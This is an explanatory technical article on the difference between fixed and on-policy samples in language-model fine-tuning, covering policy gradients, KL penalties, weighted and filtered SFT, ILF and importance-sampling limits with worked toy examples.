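# Fixed Samples versus On-Policy Samples in Language-Model Fine-Tuning

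## What is the difference between fixed and on-policy samples?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, solve problems more reliably or respond in ways that people prefer. Most methods need example responses, which developers can get in two ways. They can collect responses once, from people, another model or an early copy of the same model, and use them throughout training. These are called fixed samples. Or they can have the model generate new responses during training, score them, train on them and discard them. Responses that come from the model in its current state are called on-policy samples.

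Generating fresh responses takes computing time. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that on-policy training requires a developer to keep generating text throughout training, while off-policy training can use existing data. To see what a developer gives up by reusing data, one has to write down what training is meant to maximise.

### The model as a policy

A language model builds a response out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until a token comes up that marks the end. If the first token had probability 0.5 and the second, given the first, had probability 0.4, the two together had probability 0.2. In general, for a prompt x and a response y of T tokens,

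π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to text, treating the prompt and the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit a difference between text and a game or a robot. In text, the next situation is always the old text plus the chosen token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Changing the probability of an early token therefore also changes which beginnings the model is likely to have to continue.

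### Reward and expected reward

A reward r(x, y) is a numerical score for how good response y is for prompt x. It may come from a rule, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of responses. Some developers use another language model to score responses. The whole response usually receives a single score, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

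The expected reward of a policy is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability that the policy gives each response:

J(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y).

E stands for an average, and its subscript names the distribution that does the weighting. With many prompts, J averages over those too.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 3?" and the model can give only two responses: "51", with reward 1, and "41", with reward 0. A policy that gives each response probability 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5. A real model has too many possible responses for any computer to list, so developers estimate the expected reward J by drawing a batch of responses from the current policy and averaging their rewards. This estimate is unbiased because each response is drawn with the probability π_θ gives it. If the responses came from a different distribution, the average would estimate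 the expected reward under that distribution instead.

### KL divergence and the penalty for drift

Training for reward alone can carry a model a long way from where it began, so it helps to have a measure of distance between two policies. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

D_KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, because the average is weighted by P's probabilities. If P gives the two toy responses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then with natural logarithms D_KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.51 and D_KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.37.

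Both directions of the KL divergence occur in fine-tuning. The forward KL, D_KL(q ‖ π_θ), averages over responses from the sampling distribution q, which is whatever produced the training responses. It is large when the policy π_θ gives little probability to responses that q often produces. The reverse KL, D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses. It is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of a model, usually the one from which fine-tuning starts.

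Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with a reward model, commonly subtracts the reverse KL from the reward:

J_β(θ) = E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets the strength. The policy that maximises J_β has a closed form:

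π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the reference gives the two toy responses equal probability, the best policy at β = 1 gives "51" a probability of 0.73, and at β = 0.25 it gives 0.98. The penalty is less common than it was. In training on problems with checkable answers, Lambert reports, many developers now switch it off.

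### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) involves no reward at all. It raises the probability of given responses, by maximising

E_{y∼q}[log π_θ(y | x)].

SFT raises E_{y∼q}[log π_θ(y | x)]. This lowers the forward KL, D_KL(q ‖ π_θ) = E_{y∼q}[log q(y | x)] − E_{y∼q}[log π_θ(y | x)], because the first term does not contain θ. *Lecture 10*, from the website of Lambert's book, notes more generally that the direction of the KL depends on where the samples come from. Since q does not change as the model trains, a fixed dataset never goes out of date for the purpose of imitating its source. However, *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns training on a stronger model's responses, notes that such an objective does not directly optimise how the trained model performs on text it generates itself.

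Maximising expected reward calls for the gradient of J, the direction in which to nudge θ so that J rises fastest. The derivation is short:

∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

= Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)

= E_{y∼π_θ}[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

The reward does not depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities. The second line uses ∇log π = ∇π / π, and the third expresses the sum as an average, which is the policy gradient. To use it, a developer draws responses from the policy, multiplies each reward by the direction that would make that response more likely, averages the results, and takes a step in that direction.

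Most implementations also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for the prompt, and call the difference an advantage. Responses that score above the baseline then become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. A baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. This is because the average of ∇log π_θ under π_θ is Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x), which is zero because it is the gradient of a sum that always equals one.

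Both results depend on the subscript π_θ, which means that expected reward is an average over samples from the current policy. Each update changes that policy, so a batch sampled before the update no longer matches the distribution that defines expected reward. SFT doesn't have this problem because its loss is averaged over a dataset that doesn't depend on the model being trained.

### What happens to the average when the policy moves

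In the earlier 17 × 3 example, suppose a developer draws 100 responses from the policy that gives each answer probability 0.5, and gets 50 of each. The average reward is 0.5, which is also the true expected reward. Training then raises the probability of "51" to 0.9.

| Probability of "51" | True expected reward | Average reward over the 100 old samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (when the samples were new) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
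| 0.9 (training went well) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (training went badly) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The last column cannot change, because it is the average of 100 stored numbers and does not depend on θ, so a developer who watched only that column could not tell the good run from the bad one.

The gradient estimate is also wrong, though less visibly. Let p be the probability of "51", and let the policy have a single parameter s, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Then ∇log π_θ is 1 − p for "51" and −p for "41". The true gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p), while the stored samples give ½(1 − p). The two agree at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, the true gradient is 0.09 and the stored samples give 0.05. At p = 0.1, the true gradient is also 0.09, but the stored samples give 0.45, which is five times too large. The stored samples give the true gradient multiplied by the old probability of "51" divided by the new one.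 Importance weights are the inverse of this ratio, so they can in principle correct the error. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward now also changes the update, because the average of ∇log π_θ over the stored samples is ½ − p, which is zero only at the start.

### On-policy and online are different things

The distinction between on-policy and off-policy samples gets mixed up in this literature with the distinction between online and offline training. A sample is on-policy if the current policy generated it and off-policy if it came from anything else, such as a person, another model, or the same model earlier in training. Training is online if new responses keep arriving while it runs and offline if the dataset is complete before it starts. Zhao and colleagues separate the two distinctions and base their survey on whether samples are on-policy or off-policy.

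Even so, many authors use one word for both distinctions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO method described below, uses "online" for samples from the policy as it trains and "offline" for samples from the initial SFT model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues likewise use "online" for runs that sample from the current policy and "offline" for runs that use a fixed dataset. They kept the loss function the same in both, which isolates the effect of the samples. "On-policy" also has a loose sense. According to *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's book, people who work on preference tuning often apply it to responses from the model as it was before preference training. In the strict sense, those responses stop being on-policy after the first update.

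*DeepSeekMath* also writes the methods' updates in a common form, as an average of ∇log π_θ over responses from some source, with each response weighted by a coefficient that sets how much to raise or lower its probability. SFT uses a dataset as the source and a coefficient of 1. Filtered self-training samples the model's own answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as if they were demonstrations. Those samples can come from either the starting model or the current one, with no other change to the method.

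| Method | What it does | Source of responses | On-policy or off-policy | Online or offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Raises the probability of given responses | People or another model | Off-policy | Offline |
| Filtered self-training, sampled once | Trains on the model's own correct answers | Starting model | On-policy for the first update only | Offline |
| Filtered self-training, sampled continuously | The same | Current policy | On-policy | Online |
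| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Raises preferred responses relative to rejected ones | Starting model or other models | On-policy for the first update at most | Offline |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | Pushes responses up or down by their advantage, and limits each change | Current policy, renewed every few updates | On-policy, nearly | Online |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | The same, with the average reward of a group of responses as baseline | Current policy, renewed every few updates | On-policy, nearly | Online |

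To derive DPO, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed form for π_opt to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. A developer can then fit the policy directly to people's comparisons of two responses, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. In the standard procedure, the pairs come from the reference policy. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, where the responses may come from other models. Some variants sample new pairs from the current model, and Lambert calls these online DPO.

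The table leaves out one combination, online but off-policy training. It arises when one set of machines generates responses while another trains the model. New responses keep arriving, but they come from a copy of the model that is some updates behind.

PPO and GRPO are only nearly on-policy for a similar reason. PPO draws a batch from the policy and makes several passes over it before drawing the next. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They warned that repeating the plain policy-gradient step on one batch lacks a sound justification and often produces destructively large updates. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by an importance weight and removes the incentive to push that weight beyond a narrow band around 1, for instance from 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO does the same but drops the extra network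 that PPO uses to estimate the baseline. Instead, it samples a group of n responses for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Yang and colleagues still count both methods as on-policy, since the weights correct only for the small shift that builds up within one batch. They describe current reinforcement learning on language models as "overwhelmingly on-policy". Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch is usual, but only the first of those steps is on-policy by the strict definition. DPO on pairs from the starting model is the extreme case, because it takes all of its training steps on a single batch.

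## What does training on fixed samples optimise?

Likelihood training on a fixed dataset moves the model towards a distribution over responses that depends on where the responses came from and how much weight each one has in the loss. Both are set before training starts, so a developer can work out which distribution the model would reach with enough data and a flexible enough model, and compare it with the policy that maximises expected reward.

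### How samples and weights set the target

Suppose the stored responses come from a sampling distribution q, and the developer gives each one a weight w(x, y) that is zero or positive. Weighted SFT minimises

L(θ) = −E_{y∼q}[w(x, y) log π_θ(y | x)] = −Σ_y q(y | x) w(x, y) log π_θ(y | x).

The loss contains q and w only as a product, so doubling a response's weight has the same effect as sampling it twice as often. Let w̄(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) w(x, y) be the average weight for the prompt. Dividing the product by w̄(x) makes it a probability distribution,

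π_w(y | x) = q(y | x) w(x, y) / w̄(x),

and the loss for that prompt becomes

L(θ) = w̄(x) [D_KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) + H(π_w)].

H(π_w) is the entropy of π_w, a measure of its spread, and does not depend on θ. The loss is therefore smallest when π_θ equals π_w. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state this identity and use it to compare training methods by the distribution each one fits. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of a final answer.)

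With many prompts, the average weight w̄(x) sets how much each prompt counts. A model that could fit every prompt exactly would end at π_w regardless of w̄(x). A real model can't, so it fits prompts with a large average weight more closely.

The identity breaks down if weights can be negative, as they can be when a developer subtracts a baseline from the reward. For the stored answers to "What is 17 × 3?", half of them "51" and half "41", subtracting a baseline of 0.5 makes the gradient 0.25 whatever the current probability of "51". The parameter s therefore grows without limit, and training has no distribution to settle on. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the negative examples as a simple way to avoid the breakdown they can cause. Removing them leaves reward-weighted SFT, which has a finite target.

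### What common weightings fit

Plain SFT gives every response a weight of 1, so its target is q itself. Keeping only correct responses gives them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so the target is q restricted to correct responses and scaled up to add to one. If the source wrote one correct solution three times as often as another, the trained model will too. Weighting by the raw reward gives a target proportional to q(y | x) r(x, y). A developer can also sample from the reference policy and weight each response by exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). The target is then π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), which is π_opt, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward J_β.

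An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how much these targets can differ. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, and all the samples come from the reference policy.

| Weight | Target probabilities | Expected reward | J_β at β = 1 | J_β at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every response | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
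| Raw reward | 0, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 1 if the reward is 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.84 |
| exp(r/β)/Z with β = 1 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| exp(r/β)/Z with β = 0.1 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.55 | 0.84 |

Keeping only the best response is worse than not training at all under the heavy penalty (β = 1), but it comes within 0.001 of the optimum under the light penalty (β = 0.1). Whether filtering gets close to the optimum therefore depends largely on how much the developer cares about staying near the reference policy.

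The size of the miss has an exact formula. Rearranging the closed form for π_opt gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into J_β gives, for any policy π and a single prompt,

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term is the best attainable value, so a model that fits π_w instead of π_opt falls short of that value by β D_KL(π_w ‖ π_opt). More data and longer training do not reduce this shortfall, because they only bring the model closer to π_w.

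Shu and colleagues work through a case with the same numbers as the 17 × 3 example. At β = 1, raw-reward weighting raises the probability of the rewarded response to 1 instead of the optimal 0.73, and the resulting policy scores log(1/0.73), or 0.31, below the best policy. As a check, a policy that always answers "51" gets a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of log 2, for a score of 0.307, compared with 0.620 for the best policy and 0.5 for the untrained one. At β = 0.25, the gap between raw-reward weighting and the best policy falls to 0.005.

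Shu and colleagues also prove the converse, that the target equals π_opt only if the weights are proportional to π_opt(y | x)/q(y | x), up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. For samples from the reference policy, the only choice is therefore exp(r/β)/Z. For samples from any other source, the weight needs an extra factor of π_ref/q. A developer who applies exponential weights to another model's responses without this factor fits q(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), suitably scaled, which is the optimum for a penalty on distance from that other model.

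The BOLT training method samples several responses per prompt from the reference policy, estimates Z from those samples and then runs ordinary weighted SFT. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, scored 90.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training with BOLT, and 89.2% after training on samples from the same reference policy weighted by raw reward. On the harder MATH benchmark, the scores were 62.0% and 58.4% respectively. Each score comes from a single run.

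These results support the theory less than they appear to. Under the theorem, exponential weights give a higher KL-penalised reward, but the benchmarks measure accuracy. With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw-reward target contains only correct answers, so it is more accurate than the exponential target on the training prompts. BOLT's advantage on new problems must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is the weight given to each prompt. Under raw-reward weights, w̄(x) is the share of correct samples, so easy prompts count the most, while BOLT scales every prompt to the same total weight. Shu and colleagues did not vary the exponential and the scaling separately.

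### Why the first step is right and later steps are not

Training on stored samples with raw-reward weights follows the gradient

E_{y∼q}[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)].

If the samples come from the starting model, then q = π_θ at the first step and the stored-sample gradient equals the policy gradient. After one update, the policy gradient is E_{y∼q}[(π_θ(y | x)/q(y | x)) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)], and the stored-sample gradient lacks the ratio π_θ/q.

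In the 17 × 3 example, the missing ratio affects only the speed of learning, because both gradients keep raising the probability of "51" until it reaches 1. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives an example showing that the missing ratio can also change the policy that training ends with. An agent chooses between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The data comes from a policy that pulls each lever equally often, and the developer keeps only the pulls that earned a reward. Two thirds of those are right pulls and one third are left pulls, so SFT ends with a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time.

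The table compares the two gradients for this example, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability of pulling right, as before. The true gradient is ½p(1 − p), and the gradient from stored samples is ½ − ¾p.

| p | Expected reward | True gradient | Gradient from stored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.080 | −0.100 |

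Once p exceeds 2/3, training on the stored samples moves the policy back towards the worse lever. The agent ends with an expected reward of 5/6, when it could have had 1. Qin and Springenberg attribute this shortfall to discarding the failures, because the filtered data contain the left lever's successes but don't show how often it failed.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) makes the same comparison from the other direction. It rewrites the plain SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples. For a single demonstration y_d,

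∇log π_θ(y_d | x) = E_{y∼π_θ}[(1/π_θ(y | x)) · 1{y = y_d} ∇log π_θ(y | x)],

where 1{y = y_d} is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Seen this way, SFT is a policy gradient with a reward for copying the demonstration and an extra weight of 1/π_θ, which is very large for demonstrations that the model finds unlikely. The paper blames this weight for much of SFT's poorer generalisation. Its remedy multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability of that token. By the product rule above, the target for each token then becomes proportional to q times π_θ, so it moves as the model moves.

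### Filtered training as a lower bound on expected reward

Even with the wrong gradient, training on filtered samples usually improves a model, and there is a reason for this. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Qin and Springenberg apply this to the ratio π_θ/q. If rewards are never negative and q gives some probability to every response that π_θ can produce,

J(θ) = E_{y∼q}[(π_θ(y | x)/q(y | x)) r(x, y)] ≥ E_{y∼q}[r(x, y) log π_θ(y | x)] + C,

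where C collects the terms without θ. With rewards of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the objective of SFT on the correct responses, apart from constants. Filtered SFT therefore maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Qin and Springenberg credit the inequality to earlier work on reinforcement learning in robotics and apply it to language models.

If the samples come from the starting model, the ratio is 1 everywhere when training begins, and the bound equals J. Since J can't be below the bound, any training that raises the bound must also raise J above its starting value. This guarantees an improvement but not its size. If the samples come from another model or from people, the bound may be well below J before training begins, so raising it no longer guarantees a higher J.

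The bound loosens as the policy moves, because the gap between u and 1 + log u grows as u moves away from 1 in either direction. In the two-lever example, J and the bound both start at 0.75. At p = 2/3, the bound reaches its maximum of 0.79, while J is 0.83. At p = 0.95, J has risen to 0.975 and the bound has fallen to 0.50. As p approaches 1, the bound falls without limit, because the policy gives a probability close to zero to the successful left pulls still in the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* similarly concludes that, without negative examples, training favours policies close to the source, which limits progress until the developer draws new samples.

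Qin and Springenberg propose tightening the bound by weighting each stored response with m(y | x)/q(y | x), where m is a slightly older copy of the policy. The bound approaches J as m approaches π_θ. With this weighting, the agent in the two-lever example learns to pull right every time. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the same weighted bound.

The experimental support is modest. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated solutions written by another model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the weighted version scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1% compared with 60.6%, and on MATH 500 the two scored almost the same. Qin and Springenberg could not compute q for the model that wrote the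 solutions, so they used the starting model in its place. The weights therefore measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model, and the bound does not strictly apply. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran the weighted version as a baseline and found that its own method trained in a similar way and ended with better results.

### When one round of filtering is enough

Fixed samples need not do harm. Suppose each response is either right or wrong, the developer has unlimited samples, and the model can fit its target exactly. If the developer keeps only the correct responses and trains on them once, the model will produce only correct responses on every prompt where the source had any chance of success. Its expected reward on those prompts is 1, so fresh sampling could not improve it. The samples stop representing the model early in training, but this doesn't affect the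 result. Real training falls short of this ideal for several reasons.

With finite samples, many prompts have no correct response to keep. If the source solves a problem 1% of the time and the developer draws eight responses, all eight are wrong with probability 0.92. Filtering then drops the problem from training, and it is most likely to drop the problems that are hardest for the model.

A model also fits its targets only partly, because developers stop after a few passes to keep it from memorising the examples and because some behaviour is hard to change. Partial fitting can cause the two-lever problem again even when the checker is never wrong. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often to solve an equation, and makes an arithmetic slip half the time with the first but never with the second. If training changes which method it starts with but not how often it slips, filtering out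 wrong answers leads it to use the second method two thirds of the time.

With graded rewards, training falls short of the highest possible expected reward even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. In the three-response example, raw-reward weighting stops at an expected reward of 0.79 because the mediocre response keeps a share of the probability. A filter with a higher threshold removes that response but leaves fewer examples to train on. Qin and Springenberg measured how much the grades help on simulated walking robots. They kept the best 10% of recorded attempts and sampled the better ones of these more often. On recordings of mixed quality, this sampling raised the score from 58.8 to 66.2 on one robot and from 79.0 to 84.9 on another. It made little difference on recordings of expert behaviour, presumably because the attempts were all about equally good.

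The remaining source of loss is the KL penalty, which matters only to developers who use it. Many have switched it off, and for them a policy that gives only correct answers has not gone past the optimum.

### The cost of missing responses

Weights can shift probability between stored responses, but they can't add a response that is not there. Shu and colleagues put a price on this. For a given prompt, let S be the set of stored responses and P(S) their total probability under π_opt. Among all policies that produce only responses from S, the best one falls short of the optimum by

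β log(1/P(S)).

The formula follows from minimising β D_KL(π ‖ π_opt) over policies π that produce only responses in S. The best such policy keeps π_opt's proportions within S and multiplies each probability there by 1/P(S). The log ratio of π to π_opt is then log(1/P(S)) for every response in S, so its average under π, which is the KL divergence, is also log(1/P(S)).

In the 17 × 3 example at β = 1, a dataset with no "51" in it has P(S) = 0.27 and a shortfall of 1.31. At β = 0.25 the shortfall is 1.00, and as β shrinks it approaches 1, the reward lost by answering "41" every time. A dataset with no "41" has a shortfall of 0.31 at β = 1, the same as raw-reward weighting, because both leave the policy answering only "51". Further passes over the data do not change the shortfall. Only new samples can lower it, whether they come from the same source or, as in BOLT's repeated rounds, from the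 improved model. Lowering β makes the weights favour good responses more strongly, but it does not make those responses more likely to appear in the data. It also reduces the effective sample size, since a few responses then carry most of the weight.

The formula needs careful interpretation for long texts. Suppose the dataset holds eight correct solutions to a problem, and π_opt gives each exact wording a probability of one in a billion. The formula then gives 18.6β, although nothing useful is missing, because it describes a policy that can produce only those eight texts. A neural network trained on them will also produce solutions with other wordings, and perhaps some with other methods. The formula is more informative if S stands for kinds of response, such as all those that reach a particular final answer. Shu and colleagues recommend checking before training how often each prompt has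 a useful response in the data. They did not record this in their logs, so their experiments do not show how much of BOLT's remaining error came from missing responses.

### An early case: Imitation learning from Language Feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, proposed a method that has most of these issues. In Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), a model writes a first draft, such as a summary of a Reddit post, and a person describes its main shortcoming in a sentence or two. A second model uses the comment to write several refinements, five for each post in the experiments. A language model scores how well each refinement incorporates the comment, and the developer fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one.

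Scheurer and colleagues' stated aim is to fit a distribution proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the score. (Their main derivation uses β for what is 1/β here.) The refinements come from a different distribution q, so each should be weighted in proportion to exp(R/β)/q. Nobody can compute q, because it sums over every draft the model might have written and every comment a person might have made. They therefore assume that q is constant, arguing that good human feedback makes all the samples about equally good. They also let β go to zero, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring refinement.

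"Constant" here means equal across the samples being weighted, not unchanging over time. In the full algorithm, the current model writes the drafts, so q changes after every round of fine-tuning.

The assumption discards the correction for how often the procedure produces each refinement. Without that correction, the product rule gives a target proportional to q exp(R/β), which favours the refinements that the second model is most likely to write. When β is close to zero, the omission doesn't affect which of the five refinements is chosen, because the highest score outweighs any finite difference in q. It still affects what the model learns, because choosing the best of five makes no response more than five times as likely as it was under q. By the formula that Scheurer and colleagues use for best-of-n selection, the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of only about 0.8 from q. ILF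 therefore trains on a somewhat improved version of q, which can be far from the distribution ILF was meant to fit. This may be preferable, since dividing by q would have given extra weight to the oddest refinements.

The main experiment used a single round with 5,000 posts. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote the drafts, so the drafts were already off-policy before they were refined. Fine-tuning on the fixed set of refined drafts worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Human judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time after fine-tuning on refined drafts, 28.9% after fine-tuning on human-written summaries, and 27.3% after fine-tuning on unrefined drafts, each with a standard error of 1.7 points.

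An appendix tests whether repeated rounds of 100 refinements do better. It compares each model with one trained on the same number of refinements from the first round only. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Model with repeated rounds | Comparison model | Win rate (standard error 1.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, trained in sequence | 200 first-round refinements, in two stages | 53.2% |
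| Two rounds, trained in sequence | 200 first-round refinements, all at once | 49.4% |
| Three rounds, trained in sequence | 300 first-round refinements, all at once | 50.9% |
| Two rounds, pooled and trained from scratch | 200 first-round refinements, all at once | 48.9% |
| Three rounds, pooled and trained from scratch | 300 first-round refinements, all at once | 55.6% |

Only the last result is clearly above 50%. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that models trained in sequence forgot some of what they learned in earlier rounds. That would explain why pooling the data helped after three rounds, but they could not explain why it did not help after two. The test was also only partial, because the updated model wrote the new drafts but the same instruction-tuned model still wrote the refinements, so the updated model never trained on its own text.

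## Can old samples be reweighted to match the current model?

Old samples give the wrong average because they contain each response in the proportion that the sampling distribution q gave it. A developer who recorded those probabilities can correct the proportions afterwards, by multiplying each response's contribution by

w(x, y) = π_θ(y | x) / q(y | x).

A response with weight w counts as if q had produced it w times as often, so the weighted samples represent π_θ. This ratio is the importance weight, and the method is importance sampling. One line shows that it works:

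J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(x, y) = Σ_y q(y | x) · [π_θ(y | x)/q(y | x)] · r(x, y) = E_{y∼q}[w(x, y) r(x, y)].

Dividing by q requires q to give nonzero probability to every response that π_θ can produce. If it does, the weighted average is unbiased for any number of samples. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) states the same condition for the reweighted policy gradient.

In the 17 × 3 example, the developer has 50 stored copies each of "51" and "41". If the policy now gives "51" a probability of 0.9, the weights are 1.8 for "51" and 0.2 for "41", and the weighted average reward is 0.9, which matches the policy's expected reward. If the policy instead gives "51" a probability of 0.1, the weights swap and the average is 0.1. Without weights, the average is 0.5 in both cases.

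Those figures assume an exact 50–50 split. With random draws, the estimate has variance (E_{y∼π_θ}[w r²] − J²)/n. When the current policy gives the rewarded answer probability 0.9, the standard error from 100 old samples is 0.09, compared with 0.03 from 100 fresh ones. At 0.1 it is only 0.01, so the old samples beat fresh ones, because they contain the rewarded answer more often than the current policy would produce it. Peshkin and Mukherjee point out in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments* that following another policy can improve an estimate in this way. But successful training has the unfavourable effect, because it makes rewarded responses more common than they were in the old samples, so the responses that matter most get the largest weights.

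### Why the weights break down on long responses

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the importance weight is a product of per-token ratios. If the current policy gives every token of a 500-token response 1.02 times its old probability, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If every ratio is 0.98, the weight is about 1/24,000. The average weight under q is 1, because Σ_y q(y | x) w(x, y) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) = 1. So if a few weights are enormous, nearly all the others are close to zero, and the estimate depends mostly on a handful of responses.

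The usual measure of this damage is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single response carries all the weight. In large samples it approaches n/(1 + χ²), the form that *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) uses as its definition. Here χ² = E_{y∼q}[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far π_θ lies from q. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, show that 1 + χ² multiplies from one independent component to the next, so it grows exponentially with their number.

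Few responses have a ratio of 1.02 at every token, since some tokens become more likely and others less likely. Suppose q chooses between two equally likely options at each token, and the current policy raises the probability of one and lowers the probability of the other by the same percentage.

| Shift at each token | Tokens | 1 + χ² | Usable fraction of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1.2 | 82% |
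| 2% | 5,000 | 7.4 | 14% |
| 10% | 500 | 145 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | practically none |

A 2% shift is harmless in a 500-token response but harmful in a 5,000-token one, and 5,000 tokens is not long for a model that reasons before it answers.

The log of the weight is a sum of many token terms, so it is often roughly normal. If we treat it as normal with variance s², its mean must be −s²/2 because the average weight is 1. Then E_{y∼q}[w²] = exp(s²), and the usable fraction is exp(−s²), which is 37% at s² = 1 and 0.7% at s² = 5. The third row of the table has an s² of about 5.

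### How many samples reweighting needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, if the log weight stays close to its average under π_θ, about exp(D_KL(π_θ ‖ q)) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate reweighting. With many fewer samples, the average weight is likely to be well below 1.

One of their examples can be adapted to text. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent yes-or-no choices, and the probability of yes on each is 50% under q and 70% under the current policy. The KL divergence is 8.2, so reweighting needs about 3,700 samples. This is a rough estimate, because the log weight has a standard deviation of nearly 4 and the true requirement could be tens of times higher or lower. The chi-squared estimate is much larger, at 2.8 million samples.

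The two measures differ because chi-squared squares the weights, so rare, large ones dominate it, while KL averages their logarithms, which reduces the effect of large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two measures has no upper limit. For normal log weights, the KL divergence is s²/2, so at s² = 5 the required number of samples is about 12 by KL and 148 by chi-squared. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the smaller number right for a typical error, but a developer who cares about the occasional very bad update has reason to use the larger.

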